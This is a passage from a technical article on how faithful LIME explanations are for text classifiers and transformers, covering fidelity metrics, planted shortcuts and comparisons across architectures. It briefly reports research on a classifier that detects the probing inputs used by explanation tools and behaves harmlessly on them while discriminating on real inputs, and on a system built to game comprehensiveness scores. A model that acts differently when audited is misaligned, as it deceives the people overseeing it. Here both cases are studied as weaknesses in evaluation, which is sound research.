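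The task seems to matter more. A film review usually contains many separate signs of approval or disapproval, and each can shift the score somewhat on its own. A HotpotQA question may need two or three facts at once. Suppose the output is 1 if all the required sentences are present and 0 otherwise. The formula then gives the best weighted sum an $R^2$ of 0.67 for two required sentences and 0.43 for three, however many irrelevant sentences surround them. LIME's scores on HotpotQA were between 0.38 and 0.53. Real outputs aren't all-or-nothing, so the match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows that requiring several facts is enough to produce scores this low.

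Redundancy has the same effect. If either of two sentences is enough to answer the question, the best weighted sum again has an $R^2$ of 0.67. News articles often repeat their main point, so the number of facts needed to answer a question doesn't fully determine how well a weighted sum will fit.

These calculations don't depend on the model's architecture. Any network that answers correctly has to respond to the required facts in combination, whether or not it uses attention. Part of LIME's difficulty with language models may therefore come from the tasks people give the models.

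How much words interact also depends on the output scale. In the earlier example of two words that each add 2 to the log odds, a weighted sum fits the log odds perfectly, but the best weighted sum for the probabilities has an $R^2$ of 0.86. Some of the interactions in the probabilities that LIME fits therefore come only from the final softmax.

Switching to log odds would be an easy improvement for many classifiers, and it requires only the probabilities. But it doesn't help with "not bad", where the outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 become 2.2, −2.2, 0 and 0, and $R^2$ is still 0.5. The film-review scores in the SPEX study were also taken before the softmax, so the softmax's squashing of large scores can't explain LIME's poor fit there. Log odds also exaggerate changes near certainty. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.91, although few readers would care about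 the first change.

### Surrogates that include interactions

The simplest fix is to add a product term for each pair of words. The surrogate $0.5 - 0.4\,z'_{\text{bad}} + 0.8\,z'_{\text{not}}z'_{\text{bad}}$ reproduces all four "not bad" outputs exactly. It is also fairly easy to read, because "bad" alone lowers the score by 0.4 and "not bad" raises it by 0.4. SPEX's coefficients convert to this form, which most readers will find clearer than terms whose sign depends on whether a number is odd or even.

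Interactions are difficult to use because there are so many of them. A text of 40 words has 780 pairs, and one of 200 words has 19,900. SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid listing them all, but their explanations can still contain a hundred or more terms. Kang and colleagues say that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues describe them as harder to parse than single weights. SLALOM uses only two numbers per word, but it can't represent a phrase like "not bad".

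A decision tree can also express interactions. For "not bad", a tree can first check whether "bad" is present and return 0.5 if it isn't. If it is, the tree checks for "not" and returns 0.9 or 0.1. This tree has three leaves, the endpoints where it returns a value. The usual training procedure wouldn't find it, because that procedure starts with the word that most reduces the error on its own. That word is "not", and the resulting tree needs four leaves, one for each mask.

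Sokol and Flach tested tree surrogates on 100 ImageNet photos with Inception v3. For the network's top class, the weighted squared error was 0.0069 for the trees and 0.0343 for LIME. The trees' depth averaged about 56% of the number of image regions. A tree with a leaf for every mask can match the model exactly, but it is then only a table of the model's outputs, with 1,024 leaves for 10 regions and about a trillion for a 40-word review.

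They also ran a pilot study in which eight people used both kinds of explanation to predict how the presence of one object in a photo would affect the network's confidence in another. Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the trees than with LIME. But all of them rated the trees difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy, even though most had a background in machine learning. Eight people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that how easy an explanation feels is a poor guide to how well people understand the model.

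Most LIME variants have kept the weighted sum. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) list 15 versions, including the original and their own, and ten use some form of linear model. Their version converts a decision tree into a small neural network with gradual splits instead of sharp ones, then adjusts it to match the black box. They report consistently higher fidelity than standard surrogates on tabular data. Gradual splits are most useful for continuous numbers such as age or income, so the gain may not carry over to words, which LIME can only keep or remove.

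All these surrogates need only the model's outputs, so in terms of access they are as model-agnostic as LIME. For short film reviews, adding terms for word pairs recovers most of what a weighted sum misses, and a reader could look at just the few largest of these. For questions that depend on several facts at once, even the richer surrogates leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained, and their explanations take more effort to read.

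## What fidelity scores can and cannot show

A surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.95 has high fidelity on some set of masks. But people who rely on a LIME explanation usually want faithfulness, meaning that the explanation correctly identifies what the prediction depended on. Researchers can measure faithfulness directly only in models where they planted the reason themselves. For other models, they use several substitute scores, which can rank the same explanations differently.

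### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that the program never used.

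"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" advises against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. It also advises against comparing explanations with evidence that people have marked, because when a model gets something wrong, a faithful explanation should show the model's bad reasons, which may not match that evidence.

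Explanations can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations with content words more and so do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

Agreement with human judgment is easy to mistake for fidelity. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) used LIME to explain predictions from four sizes of the transformer DeBERTaV3. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy rose from 92.0% for the smallest model to 93.2% for the largest, but the overlap between LIME's top words and the words people had highlighted fell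 from 0.28 to 0.26. Heyen and colleagues infer some misalignment between LIME's explanations and the models' internal processes. That doesn't follow, because a larger model could get more answers right by using words that people didn't highlight, and a faithful explanation would then show those words.

### What each score compares

The size of LIME's weighted loss depends on how many copies LIME makes, so it means little by itself. $R^2$ puts it on a fixed scale:

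$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average output over the copies. This version weights the copies by the kernel. Kang and colleagues weighted all their test masks equally, so their $R^2$ values aren't directly comparable with the ones the LIME package returns.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure based on changes in the output. For words, let $r$ be a list with a 1 for each removed word and a 0 for each word that stays. Then

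$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\Bigl(\sum_j r_j w_j - (F - F_{-r})\Bigr)^2\right]$$

where $F$ is the output for the full text and $F_{-r}$ is the output after the removal. The sum is the drop that the weights predict, and $F - F_{-r}$ is the actual drop. The tester chooses which removals to average over, and lower scores are better. LIME's surrogate has a free constant and may miss the output for the original text, but infidelity measures every change from that output.

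Deletion and insertion curves, like those for the scanned documents, depend only on the ranking of the units. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced both curves for images in *RISE*. For insertion, they began with a blurred image instead of a blank one.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven text datasets with evidence marked by people. It has two scores for faithfulness, both of which apply to a chosen set of words $R$, such as the top 10% of LIME's ranking:

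$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F - F_{-R}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F - F_{R}$$

$F_{-R}$ is the probability of the predicted class without the chosen words, and $F_R$ is the probability with only those words. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

| Score | Comparison | Inputs | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
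| Weighted loss and $R^2$ | Surrogate's outputs against the model's | LIME's altered copies, or new ones of the same kind | The weights predict outputs for such copies |
| Infidelity | Predicted change against actual change | Any alterations the tester chooses | The weights predict the effects of those alterations |
| Deletion curve | Output as the top units disappear | The original with more and more missing | The top units matter while most others are present |
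| Insertion curve | Output as the top units return | A blank or blurred input with more and more restored | The top units bring back the prediction with few others present |
| Comprehensiveness | Output with and without the chosen units | The original, and the original without them | The prediction needs something in the chosen units |
| Sufficiency | Output for everything and for the chosen units alone | The original, and the chosen units alone | The chosen units are nearly enough for the prediction |

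All of these scores depend on the removal method. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region on a plain background can make a classifier predict a balloon, so they blurred the image for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

The two curves can also rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts at the original image and insertion starts far from it. In its tests, concentrated explanations did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because that test stays close to the image being explained. The paper's own method also does best on deletion.

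A correct explanation can score lower on comprehensiveness than an incomplete one. In the "not bad" example, the model returns 0.9 for both words, 0.1 for "bad" alone, 0.5 for "not" alone and 0.5 for neither. An explanation that names only "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One that names the whole phrase scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because removing both words leaves a neutral text. The whole phrase does better on sufficiency, where it gets a perfect score of zero and "not" gets 0.4.

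*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such conflicts can affect three measures at once. The proof uses a model with four on/off features that returns 20 when all are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of this model, using the two top-ranked features to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

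| Weights | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points. The features interact so strongly that knowing their separate effects barely helps predict the effect of any two together.

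Which measure is preferable depends on how people will use the explanation. The same paper discusses the notices that US lenders must send to rejected loan applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. If the record of card use were wrong, correcting it alone would lower the log odds by 4, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

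### One model, two neighbourhoods

A perfect $R^2$ in one neighbourhood is compatible with a terrible one in another. Suppose someone fits a weighted sum to the "not bad" model using only masks with at most one word removed. The surrogate has to satisfy three equations:

$$w_0 + w_{\text{not}} + w_{\text{bad}} = 0.9, \qquad w_0 + w_{\text{bad}} = 0.1, \qquad w_0 + w_{\text{not}} = 0.5$$

The fitted surrogate has weights of 0.8 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", and a constant of −0.3. It matches all three outputs, so $R^2$ is 1. But when both words are missing, the model returns 0.5 and the surrogate predicts −0.3, which is not a possible probability.

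| Masks used for the fit | "not" | "bad" | Constant | $R^2$ with at most one word removed | $R^2$ on all four masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one word removed | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| All four, counted equally | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

An $R^2$ of −1 means that the squared errors are twice as large as those of a surrogate that always predicts the average. The model is the same in both rows, but it appears perfectly explainable in one and only moderately so in the other, and "bad" matters in only one. Both sets of weights are correct for their own masks, but a reader who wants to know what deleting "bad" would do needs the first set.

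Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The weights with the lowest infidelity depend on which removals the tester chooses. If the tester removes one unit at a time, the best weights are the effects of the single deletions, here 0.8 and 0.4. With a particular weighting of larger groups, the best weights are SHAP's, here 0.4 and 0. If the tester removes "not", "bad" and the pair equally often, the best weights are about 0.53 and 0.13. The choice of removals therefore strongly affects which explanation method scores best.

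### What a high score leaves open

The LIME package calculates $R^2$ on the same copies it used for the fit, which makes the score too high. Suppose a classifier ignores a text of 40 distinct words and returns random numbers. With 100 copies, equal kernel weights and no penalty, an ordinary fit of all 40 word weights would have an average $R^2$ of 40/99, or about 0.40. With 5,000 copies, the average would be 0.008. Calculating $R^2$ on newly masked copies removes this bias, which matters mainly when queries are slow or expensive and people make few copies.

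Testing the surrogate on new masks is still not an independent test, because the new masks use the same units and removal rule as the original ones. If a classifier relies mainly on exclamation marks, which LIME never removes from a text by default, every copy in the test will still contain them. The surrogate could then have an $R^2$ of 1 without showing that the classifier relies on them.

High fidelity on masked text is also weak evidence about natural text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built a classifier that hides its reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. The classifier discriminates on real inputs but behaves harmlessly when it detects the artificial inputs these methods create. A surrogate could fit the harmless behaviour perfectly, and a high $R^2$ would then make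 a false explanation look more trustworthy.

$R^2$ also depends on how much the outputs vary. Suppose the outputs for one review have a standard deviation of 0.01 across the copies, and the surrogate's typical error is 0.008. Its $R^2$ is 0.36. For another review, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the typical error is 0.1, so the $R^2$ is 0.89. The first surrogate has the lower $R^2$, but its typical error is about twelve times smaller. Changing the units can also raise $R^2$, and in Telnoff and colleagues' study of scanned documents, the units with the highest $R^2$ had a worse insertion score than a random ranking.

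Deletion and insertion scores have the opposite weakness, since they ignore the size of the weights. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same curves as weights of 0.02 and 0.01. Someone who only needs to know which words to check first can rely on a good deletion score, but it doesn't show how far the probability would fall.

Matching a model's outputs doesn't identify its internal computation. One network might store "not bad" as a phrase, while another reverses the effect of "bad" whenever "not" comes before it. If both return the same four outputs, LIME gives them the same explanation and the same $R^2$. Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify but don't endorse. The difference between the two networks doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know what deleting words would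 do, but a researcher who wants to know how attention handles negation can't learn that from any black-box score.

Some fidelity scores are high because the explanation method guarantees them. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) uses SHAP to explain a neural network that detects electrical faults from six measurements. It reports a fidelity of 1.00 and concludes that the explanations are faithful. But this score checks whether the contributions add up to the model's output, which SHAP guarantees. An explanation that gave all the credit to one randomly chosen measurement would also score 1.00, as long as the total was right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this check trivial for methods that guarantee the total.

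High stability doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate either. Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is one that never changes, whatever the input.

Agreement between methods also proves little, because methods with the same form can make the same mistake. In the "not bad" example, SHAP gives "not" a weight of 0.4 and "bad" a weight of zero, the same weights as the weighted sum fitted to all four masks. Neither shows that deleting "bad" lowers the output by 0.4.

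Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same units, then comparing how they remove a unit, and then measuring the sampling error in each. A remaining difference counts as a real disagreement only if all of these match.

### Tests of the scores themselves

Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness scores without improving the explanations. They took a BERT classifier and trained a second BERT model to detect whether an input was an original text, only the words an explanation had selected, or the text without those words. The combined system returned the classifier's usual prediction for an original text, a probability of 1 for the predicted class when given only the selected words, and a probability of 0 when given the text without them.

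On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.38 to 0.82, while the classifier's performance on the original reviews did not change. The same manipulation raised the score for explanations made of random words from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than LIME's original 0.38.

Hsia and colleagues describe the explanations as unchanged too. This is plausible for methods that use only the original text. But LIME queries the combined system with masked copies of the text, so its explanation would stay the same only if the detector classified those copies as originals.

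This experiment shows that the comprehensiveness score can change enormously while the model's behaviour on real reviews stays the same. Because the system was built to game the score, the result doesn't prove that comprehensiveness is useless for an ordinary BERT. But ordinary networks can have a milder version of the problem by accident. For example, black patches made a ResNet predict "crossword puzzle", which spoiled the deletion test.

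Making masked texts familiar to the model only partly solves the problem. The EVAL-X benchmark scores the selected words with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, but Hsia and colleagues got the best possible scores on it with explanations that encode the answer, for example by selecting a full stop for one class and a comma for the other. Another method, ROAR, removes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model and checks how much accuracy falls. Gaps don't confuse the new model, but the test then measures a different model from the one that needed explaining.

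More recent work has not settled on a best score. *Navigating Disagreement* quotes a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single metric is sufficient for all tasks and applications. Both conclusions fit the proof about the four-feature model, because if the scores measure different things, better engineering won't make them agree.

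### Whether an inexact explanation can be good enough

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that if an explanation differs from the model, it must be wrong for some inputs, and if it never differed, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She concluded that people should use models simple enough to read directly for high-stakes decisions. Her argument is strongest when users can't tell which cases the explanation gets wrong. A loan applicant who receives a misleading list of reasons doesn't benefit from most other applicants receiving accurate ones.

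The philosopher Will Fleisher defended inexact explanations in 2022 by comparing them to idealised models in science, which can give understanding even though they are not strictly true. For example, a physicist who ignores air resistance can still explain why a dropped stone speeds up. On this view, a weighted sum that leaves out weak interactions may help a reader more than an exact account with thousands of terms.

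Jacovi and Goldberg accept much of Rudin's premise. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and critics can always find an input where it fails. But they consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods aren't perfectly faithful. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and to establish when that is enough to be useful. They warn that a model's supposed readability also needs testing, and give the dispute over attention weights as an example.

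Rudin criticises a broader claim than LIME's, since LIME's surrogate only has to match the model near one input, where it can sometimes be exact. Fleisher's defence works only if the omitted detail doesn't matter for the reader's purpose. A weighted sum may be a reasonable idealisation for a film review with many separate words of praise, but for "not bad" it leaves out the interaction between words that produces the prediction. A reader needs some indication of which case applies to benefit from an idealised explanation, and providing it is the best use of a fidelity score.

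### What a low score establishes

Low scores can support firmer conclusions than high ones. If someone fits a weight for every unit to thousands of masked copies and finds a low $R^2$ on new masks of the same kind, then no weighted sum of those units can do much better on those masks, and the explanation can't accurately predict the model's outputs there. Kang and colleagues found this kind of result for LIME on long reviews and difficult questions.

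The conclusion holds only if LIME fits all the units. The LIME package keeps ten words by default, so its $R^2$ may be low only because other words also matter. Too few copies, or test masks unlike those used for the fit, can also lower the score.

Even a properly measured low $R^2$ doesn't show why the fit is poor. The cause could be attention, badly chosen units, a removal method that produces inputs the model handles poorly, the squashing of probabilities near 0 and 1, or a task that requires combining several facts. LIME's ranking of the units may still be useful, as it was for the decision trees in the 2016 tests.

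A low comprehensiveness score does not necessarily mean that an explanation is wrong. If either of two sentences is enough to answer a question, an explanation that names only one of them scores zero even though that sentence fully supports the answer, because the model can still use the other. Heyen and colleagues noticed a similar problem with pairs of sentences that neither support nor contradict each other. Deleting words from such a pair usually leaves a pair that is still unrelated, so the prediction stays the same whichever words LIME ranked first.

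### What a LIME user should report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use methods like LIME. Its main demand is that they state the assumptions behind the numbers. For a LIME explanation of a transformer, a useful report would include:

- the class and the output scale (probability or log odds), the units, and what the model received in place of a removed unit
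- the kernel width, the number of copies, any limit on the number of words, and how much the weights varied between random seeds
- $R^2$ on new masks, with the standard deviation of the model's outputs, for the default neighbourhood and for one with only a few words missing
- a deletion test against random rankings, repeated with a second removal method
- the actual change in the output when each listed word is the only one missing

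The last item requires only one extra query per word, or ten for a default explanation, and lets a reader check the weights without understanding $R^2$. In the "not bad" example, it would show a drop of 0.4 beside the weight of zero for "bad".

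## Whether LIME does worse on deeper networks

Published comparisons don't show that LIME does consistently worse on transformers than on simpler networks, although several papers state that explanations of transformers are less faithful. LIME did about as well on BERT as on a small recurrent network in one study, better on BERT in another, and worse on BERT for some tasks in a third. All three studies changed several things besides the architecture.

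### The 2016 test

In a 2016 test, LIME found over 90% of the words that a logistic regression and a decision tree relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained both models separately on 1,600 book reviews and 1,600 DVD reviews. LIME made 15,000 altered copies of each review it explained. The models received each review as a bag of words, which records the words but not their order.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested a random forest that received the average of a review's word vectors, which no reader could interpret directly. LIME's surrogate was better than the alternatives at identifying which predictions would change when a random quarter of the features was removed. But an average also ignores word order, and each word's vector was the same in every review, so none of these tests could show how LIME performs on a network that changes a word's vector according to its context.

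### Shortcuts planted in the training data

A fairer test needs a deep network whose reasons are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such networks by planting artificial rules in real datasets. They added made-up tokens to copies of some texts, set the labels according to a rule, and mixed these texts into the training data. There were three kinds of rule:

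- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens set the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first sets the label.

The researchers also put single tokens from the two-token rules into ordinary texts without changing the labels, to keep the networks from reacting to one token of a pair alone. They trained an LSTM and a BERT model on each mixture. On new texts containing the shortcut, both types of network averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while networks trained without the shortcut scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions.

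The table shows LIME's results with 3,000 altered copies of each text and the unknown-word token in place of removed tokens. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that LIME ranked first for the single-token rule, or in the top two for the others. Rank is how far down LIME's list one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. A perfect rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

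| Dataset | Shortcut | LSTM precision | BERT precision | LSTM rank | BERT rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | Single token | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| | Token in context | 0.84 | 0.88 | 6 | 7 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.85 | 0.77 | 4 | 5 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | Single token | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| | Token in context | 0.66 | 0.77 | 82 | 97 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.80 | 0.71 | 40 | 56 |
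| Toxicity (Wikipedia comments) | Single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| | Token in context | 0.85 | 0.59 | 8 | 77 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.66 | 0.78 | 33 | 21 |

Context and order reduce LIME's precision by similar amounts on both networks. For tokens in context, precision averaged over the datasets falls from 1.00 to 0.78 on the LSTM and from 0.99 to 0.75 on BERT. For ordered pairs, it falls to 0.77 on the LSTM and 0.75 on BERT. LIME is more precise on BERT in three of the six two-token cases and on the LSTM in the other three.

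The LSTM's advantage is larger when measured by rank. For tokens in context on the Toxicity data, a reader would have to go through an average of 77 tokens in BERT's explanation to find both of the relevant ones, compared with 8 in the LSTM's. LIME usually ranked one of the two near the top and the other far down.

The comparison also depends on how LIME removes tokens. Deleting tokens instead of replacing them with the unknown-word token left average precision over all nine cases at 0.85 on the LSTM but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.76 on BERT. With the unknown-word token and only 100 copies, precision was 0.75 on the LSTM and 0.68 on BERT. Someone who uses deletion or makes few copies could therefore conclude that LIME is worse on BERT, even though precision is almost the same on both models with the unknown-word token and 3,000 copies.

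#### Finding the words without finding the rule

LIME can achieve high precision on the ordered-pair shortcut without detecting that order matters. Suppose a network has learned that "#1" before "#0" means a positive review. It returns 0.99 for a review with the tokens in that order, and 0.50 if either or both are missing. If the four ways of keeping or removing the two tokens count equally, the best weighted sum gives each token a weight of 0.245. LIME identifies both tokens, so its precision is perfect.

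A network with the token-in-context rule could produce the same four outputs, because it also requires both of its tokens. LIME would then give those two tokens weights of 0.245 as well. The two explanations look alike, although swapping the tokens would reverse the first prediction and leave the second unchanged. One word list can't show that order matters, but a reader could find out by explaining another review with the tokens reversed, where both weights would be negative.

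The two tokens always get equal weights in this example, so it doesn't explain why LIME often finds only one of them. One possible explanation is that the networks treat fragments differently from whole texts. LIME's usual sampling keeps both tokens in only about a third of the altered copies, and Bastings and colleagues verified the rules only on complete texts. If BERT reacts to one token of the pair when much of the surrounding text is missing, LIME will give that token more weight.

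A method that uses only the complete text did much better on BERT, with a precision of at least 0.96 in eight of the nine cases. It ranks tokens by the length of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. On the LSTM, however, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. LIME's precision never fell below 0.59 on either network, while every gradient-based method fell below 0.5 in at least one case, so LIME was the most consistent across the two architectures by this measure.

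The experiment can't isolate the effect of attention, because the LSTM also used attention in its final layer to combine the word vectors into one. The LSTM was also smaller, with one recurrent layer and 5.4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 12 layers and 109 million. BERT was pretrained on a large body of text, while the LSTM started with only pretrained word vectors. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

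### Where the claim about transformers came from

People often trace the idea that complex networks get worse explanations to Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues' *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). They compared explanations of a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT, training five copies of each from different random starts. The tasks were judging the relationship between two sentences (e-SNLI), classifying film reviews, and detecting the sentiment of tweets. They suggested that explanation methods may do worse on large, complex architectures such as the transformer and better on small ones such as the CNN.

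Their results for LIME don't fit that suggestion. To measure faithfulness, they masked the top-ranked 10% of the tokens, then 20%, and so on, and computed the area under the curve of the network's performance. A smaller area means a more faithful explanation. The table also gives each network's F1 score on intact texts, a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally.

| Dataset | CNN: LIME score | LSTM: LIME score | BERT: LIME score | CNN: F1 | LSTM: F1 | BERT: F1 |
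|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 56.2 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Film reviews | 59.1 | 44.4 | 59.0 | 77.3 | 56.7 | 85.6 |
| Tweets | 65.8 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 72.7 | 78.1 |

LIME scored best on BERT for two of the three datasets and never scored best on the CNN. For film reviews, the third dataset, it scored best on the LSTM, at 44.4. That score is misleading because the LSTM was a poor classifier, so its curve started low and had less area under it whichever words LIME chose.

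Dividing each LIME score by the network's F1 is a rough correction. The resulting ratios on the three datasets are 0.54, 0.69 and 0.54 for BERT, 0.65, 0.78 and 0.76 for the LSTM, and 0.73, 0.76 and 0.90 for the CNN. By this measure, LIME does best on BERT on all three datasets.

Comparing LIME with other methods on the same network avoids the problem of unequal accuracy. The best gradient-based method always beat LIME. Across the three datasets, its lead was 11, 10 and 5 points on BERT, 14, 9 and 18 on the LSTM, and 25, 10 and 30 on the CNN. So on the first and third datasets, LIME was furthest behind on the CNN, the simplest network, and on the second it was about as far behind on the CNN as on BERT.

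These figures don't prove that attention helps LIME. BERT was the only network with extensive pretraining, and the networks may react differently to masked words however the words are ranked. Testing a random ranking on each network would help separate these effects, but the published table has only one random score per dataset. LIME's scores on BERT had standard deviations of 8 to 14 points across the five copies, and BERT's lead over the LSTM on e-SNLI is smaller than that. BERT also accepted at most 512 tokens, while the film reviews averaged 835, so it couldn't process all of a typical review.

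*Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) later states the suggestion more firmly, citing Atanasova and colleagues for the claim that transformers get less faithful explanations because they have so many parameters. Its experiments covered only transformers and four explanation methods, none of which was LIME.

They did find that training matters even when the architecture stays the same. They trained transformers to give more attention to keywords, which changed performance little on most tasks. In 19 of 20 comparisons, removing fewer top-ranked tokens was then enough to change the prediction. With tokens ranked by attention, the share that had to be removed on one medical dataset fell from 25% to 14%. This may show that the explanations became more faithful, but a more fragile network would also change its prediction sooner.

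Mersha and Kalita (2026) repeat the claim in *Explainable AI*, writing that methods such as LIME disrupt the dependencies between tokens and so give misleading explanations of transformers. Their experiments compare their own method with five others, but not with LIME.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence that LIME does worse on deeper networks comes from *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which tested explanation methods on text, images and tabular data. The table shows LIME's deletion scores for several networks, including DeiT, a type of Vision Transformer, and the convolutional networks ResNet and EfficientNet.

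| Data | Network | LIME's deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | LSTM | 0.551 |
| | Transformer | 0.638 |
| AG News articles | LSTM | 0.284 |
| | Transformer | 0.285 |
| ImageNet photos | ResNet | 0.169 |
| | EfficientNet | 0.231 |
| | DeiT | 0.364 |

LIME looks worse on the transformers for film reviews and photos, and no different for news articles. But the insertion test, where a higher score is better, gives the opposite result for photos, with LIME scoring 0.841 on DeiT and 0.562 on ResNet.

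Both results make sense if DeiT recognises objects from fewer patches, because it would then keep its prediction longer as patches disappear and recover it sooner as they return, whatever the ranking. The 2022 comparison of a ResNet with a Vision Transformer found this kind of robustness. The gap between the insertion and deletion scores is a better measure of LIME's ranking, because a random ranking would have a gap of about zero if both tests filled the missing areas in the same way. LIME's gap is 0.39 on ResNet and 0.48 on DeiT, so the photos provide no clear evidence that LIME does worse on DeiT.

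*Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored explanation methods with nine fillers, on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. The deletion test's ranking of the methods depended too much on the filler to be reliable on either network. The insertion test depended on the filler much more for the transformer than for the ResNet. A comparison of architectures that uses only one filler could therefore come out differently with another.

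LIME's performance can depend more on the data than on the model. *B-cos LM* (2025) reports that LIME's comprehensiveness was 51 points on a BERT model trained on film reviews, 45 on one trained on news articles and 23 on one trained on hate speech. The models share the same architecture, so the differences must come from the tasks and from what each model learned.

Unlike the other studies, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares models that perform about equally well on the same data, known as a Rashomon set. It measures LIME's faithfulness as a rank correlation, on which random explanations score about zero. The average was 0.71 for models of house prices and 0.31 for models of wine quality. Faithfulness varied much less among the house-price models than between the two datasets. The models used tabular data and had no attention, but the same approach could work for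 text.

LIME's score also depends on which units it can remove. *TT-XAI* (2025) used LIME to explain why a classifier predicted long hospital stays from clinical text. When LIME could remove only keywords and medical terms instead of any word, its deletion score improved from 0.742 to 0.668. The test covered only 20 patients, but the change is nearly as large as the difference between the LSTM and the transformer on IMDB reviews.

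Methods that use a network's internals can beat LIME on networks without attention too. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification* (Keak, 2026) compared LIME on a ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a convolutional network's last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM generally did better on every measure. But on BERT, *LIME-LLM* did at least as well as integrated gradients at finding the words people had marked, although it uses only the model's outputs. That result concerns plausibility, but it suggests that black-box access isn't always the main obstacle.

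There is less evidence for software code. *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* (Roy, Roy and Roy, 2026) compares its own method with six established ones on four models, and reports that its method was competitive and stable. But all four models were transformers, so the comparison can't show whether explanations would be better without attention.

These results would be difficult to combine into one estimate because researchers use different tasks, removal methods and scores. Knab and colleagues note that the field has no agreed standard for evaluating LIME, and that many papers compare a new variant only with the original. One criterion in their survey, applicability, is whether a method can be used on various models. LIME easily meets this criterion, but it doesn't measure whether LIME's explanations are equally good for all those models.

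### What a clean test would need

None of these comparisons isolates attention. The table lists the main differences that remain in each, including two experiments from earlier sections.

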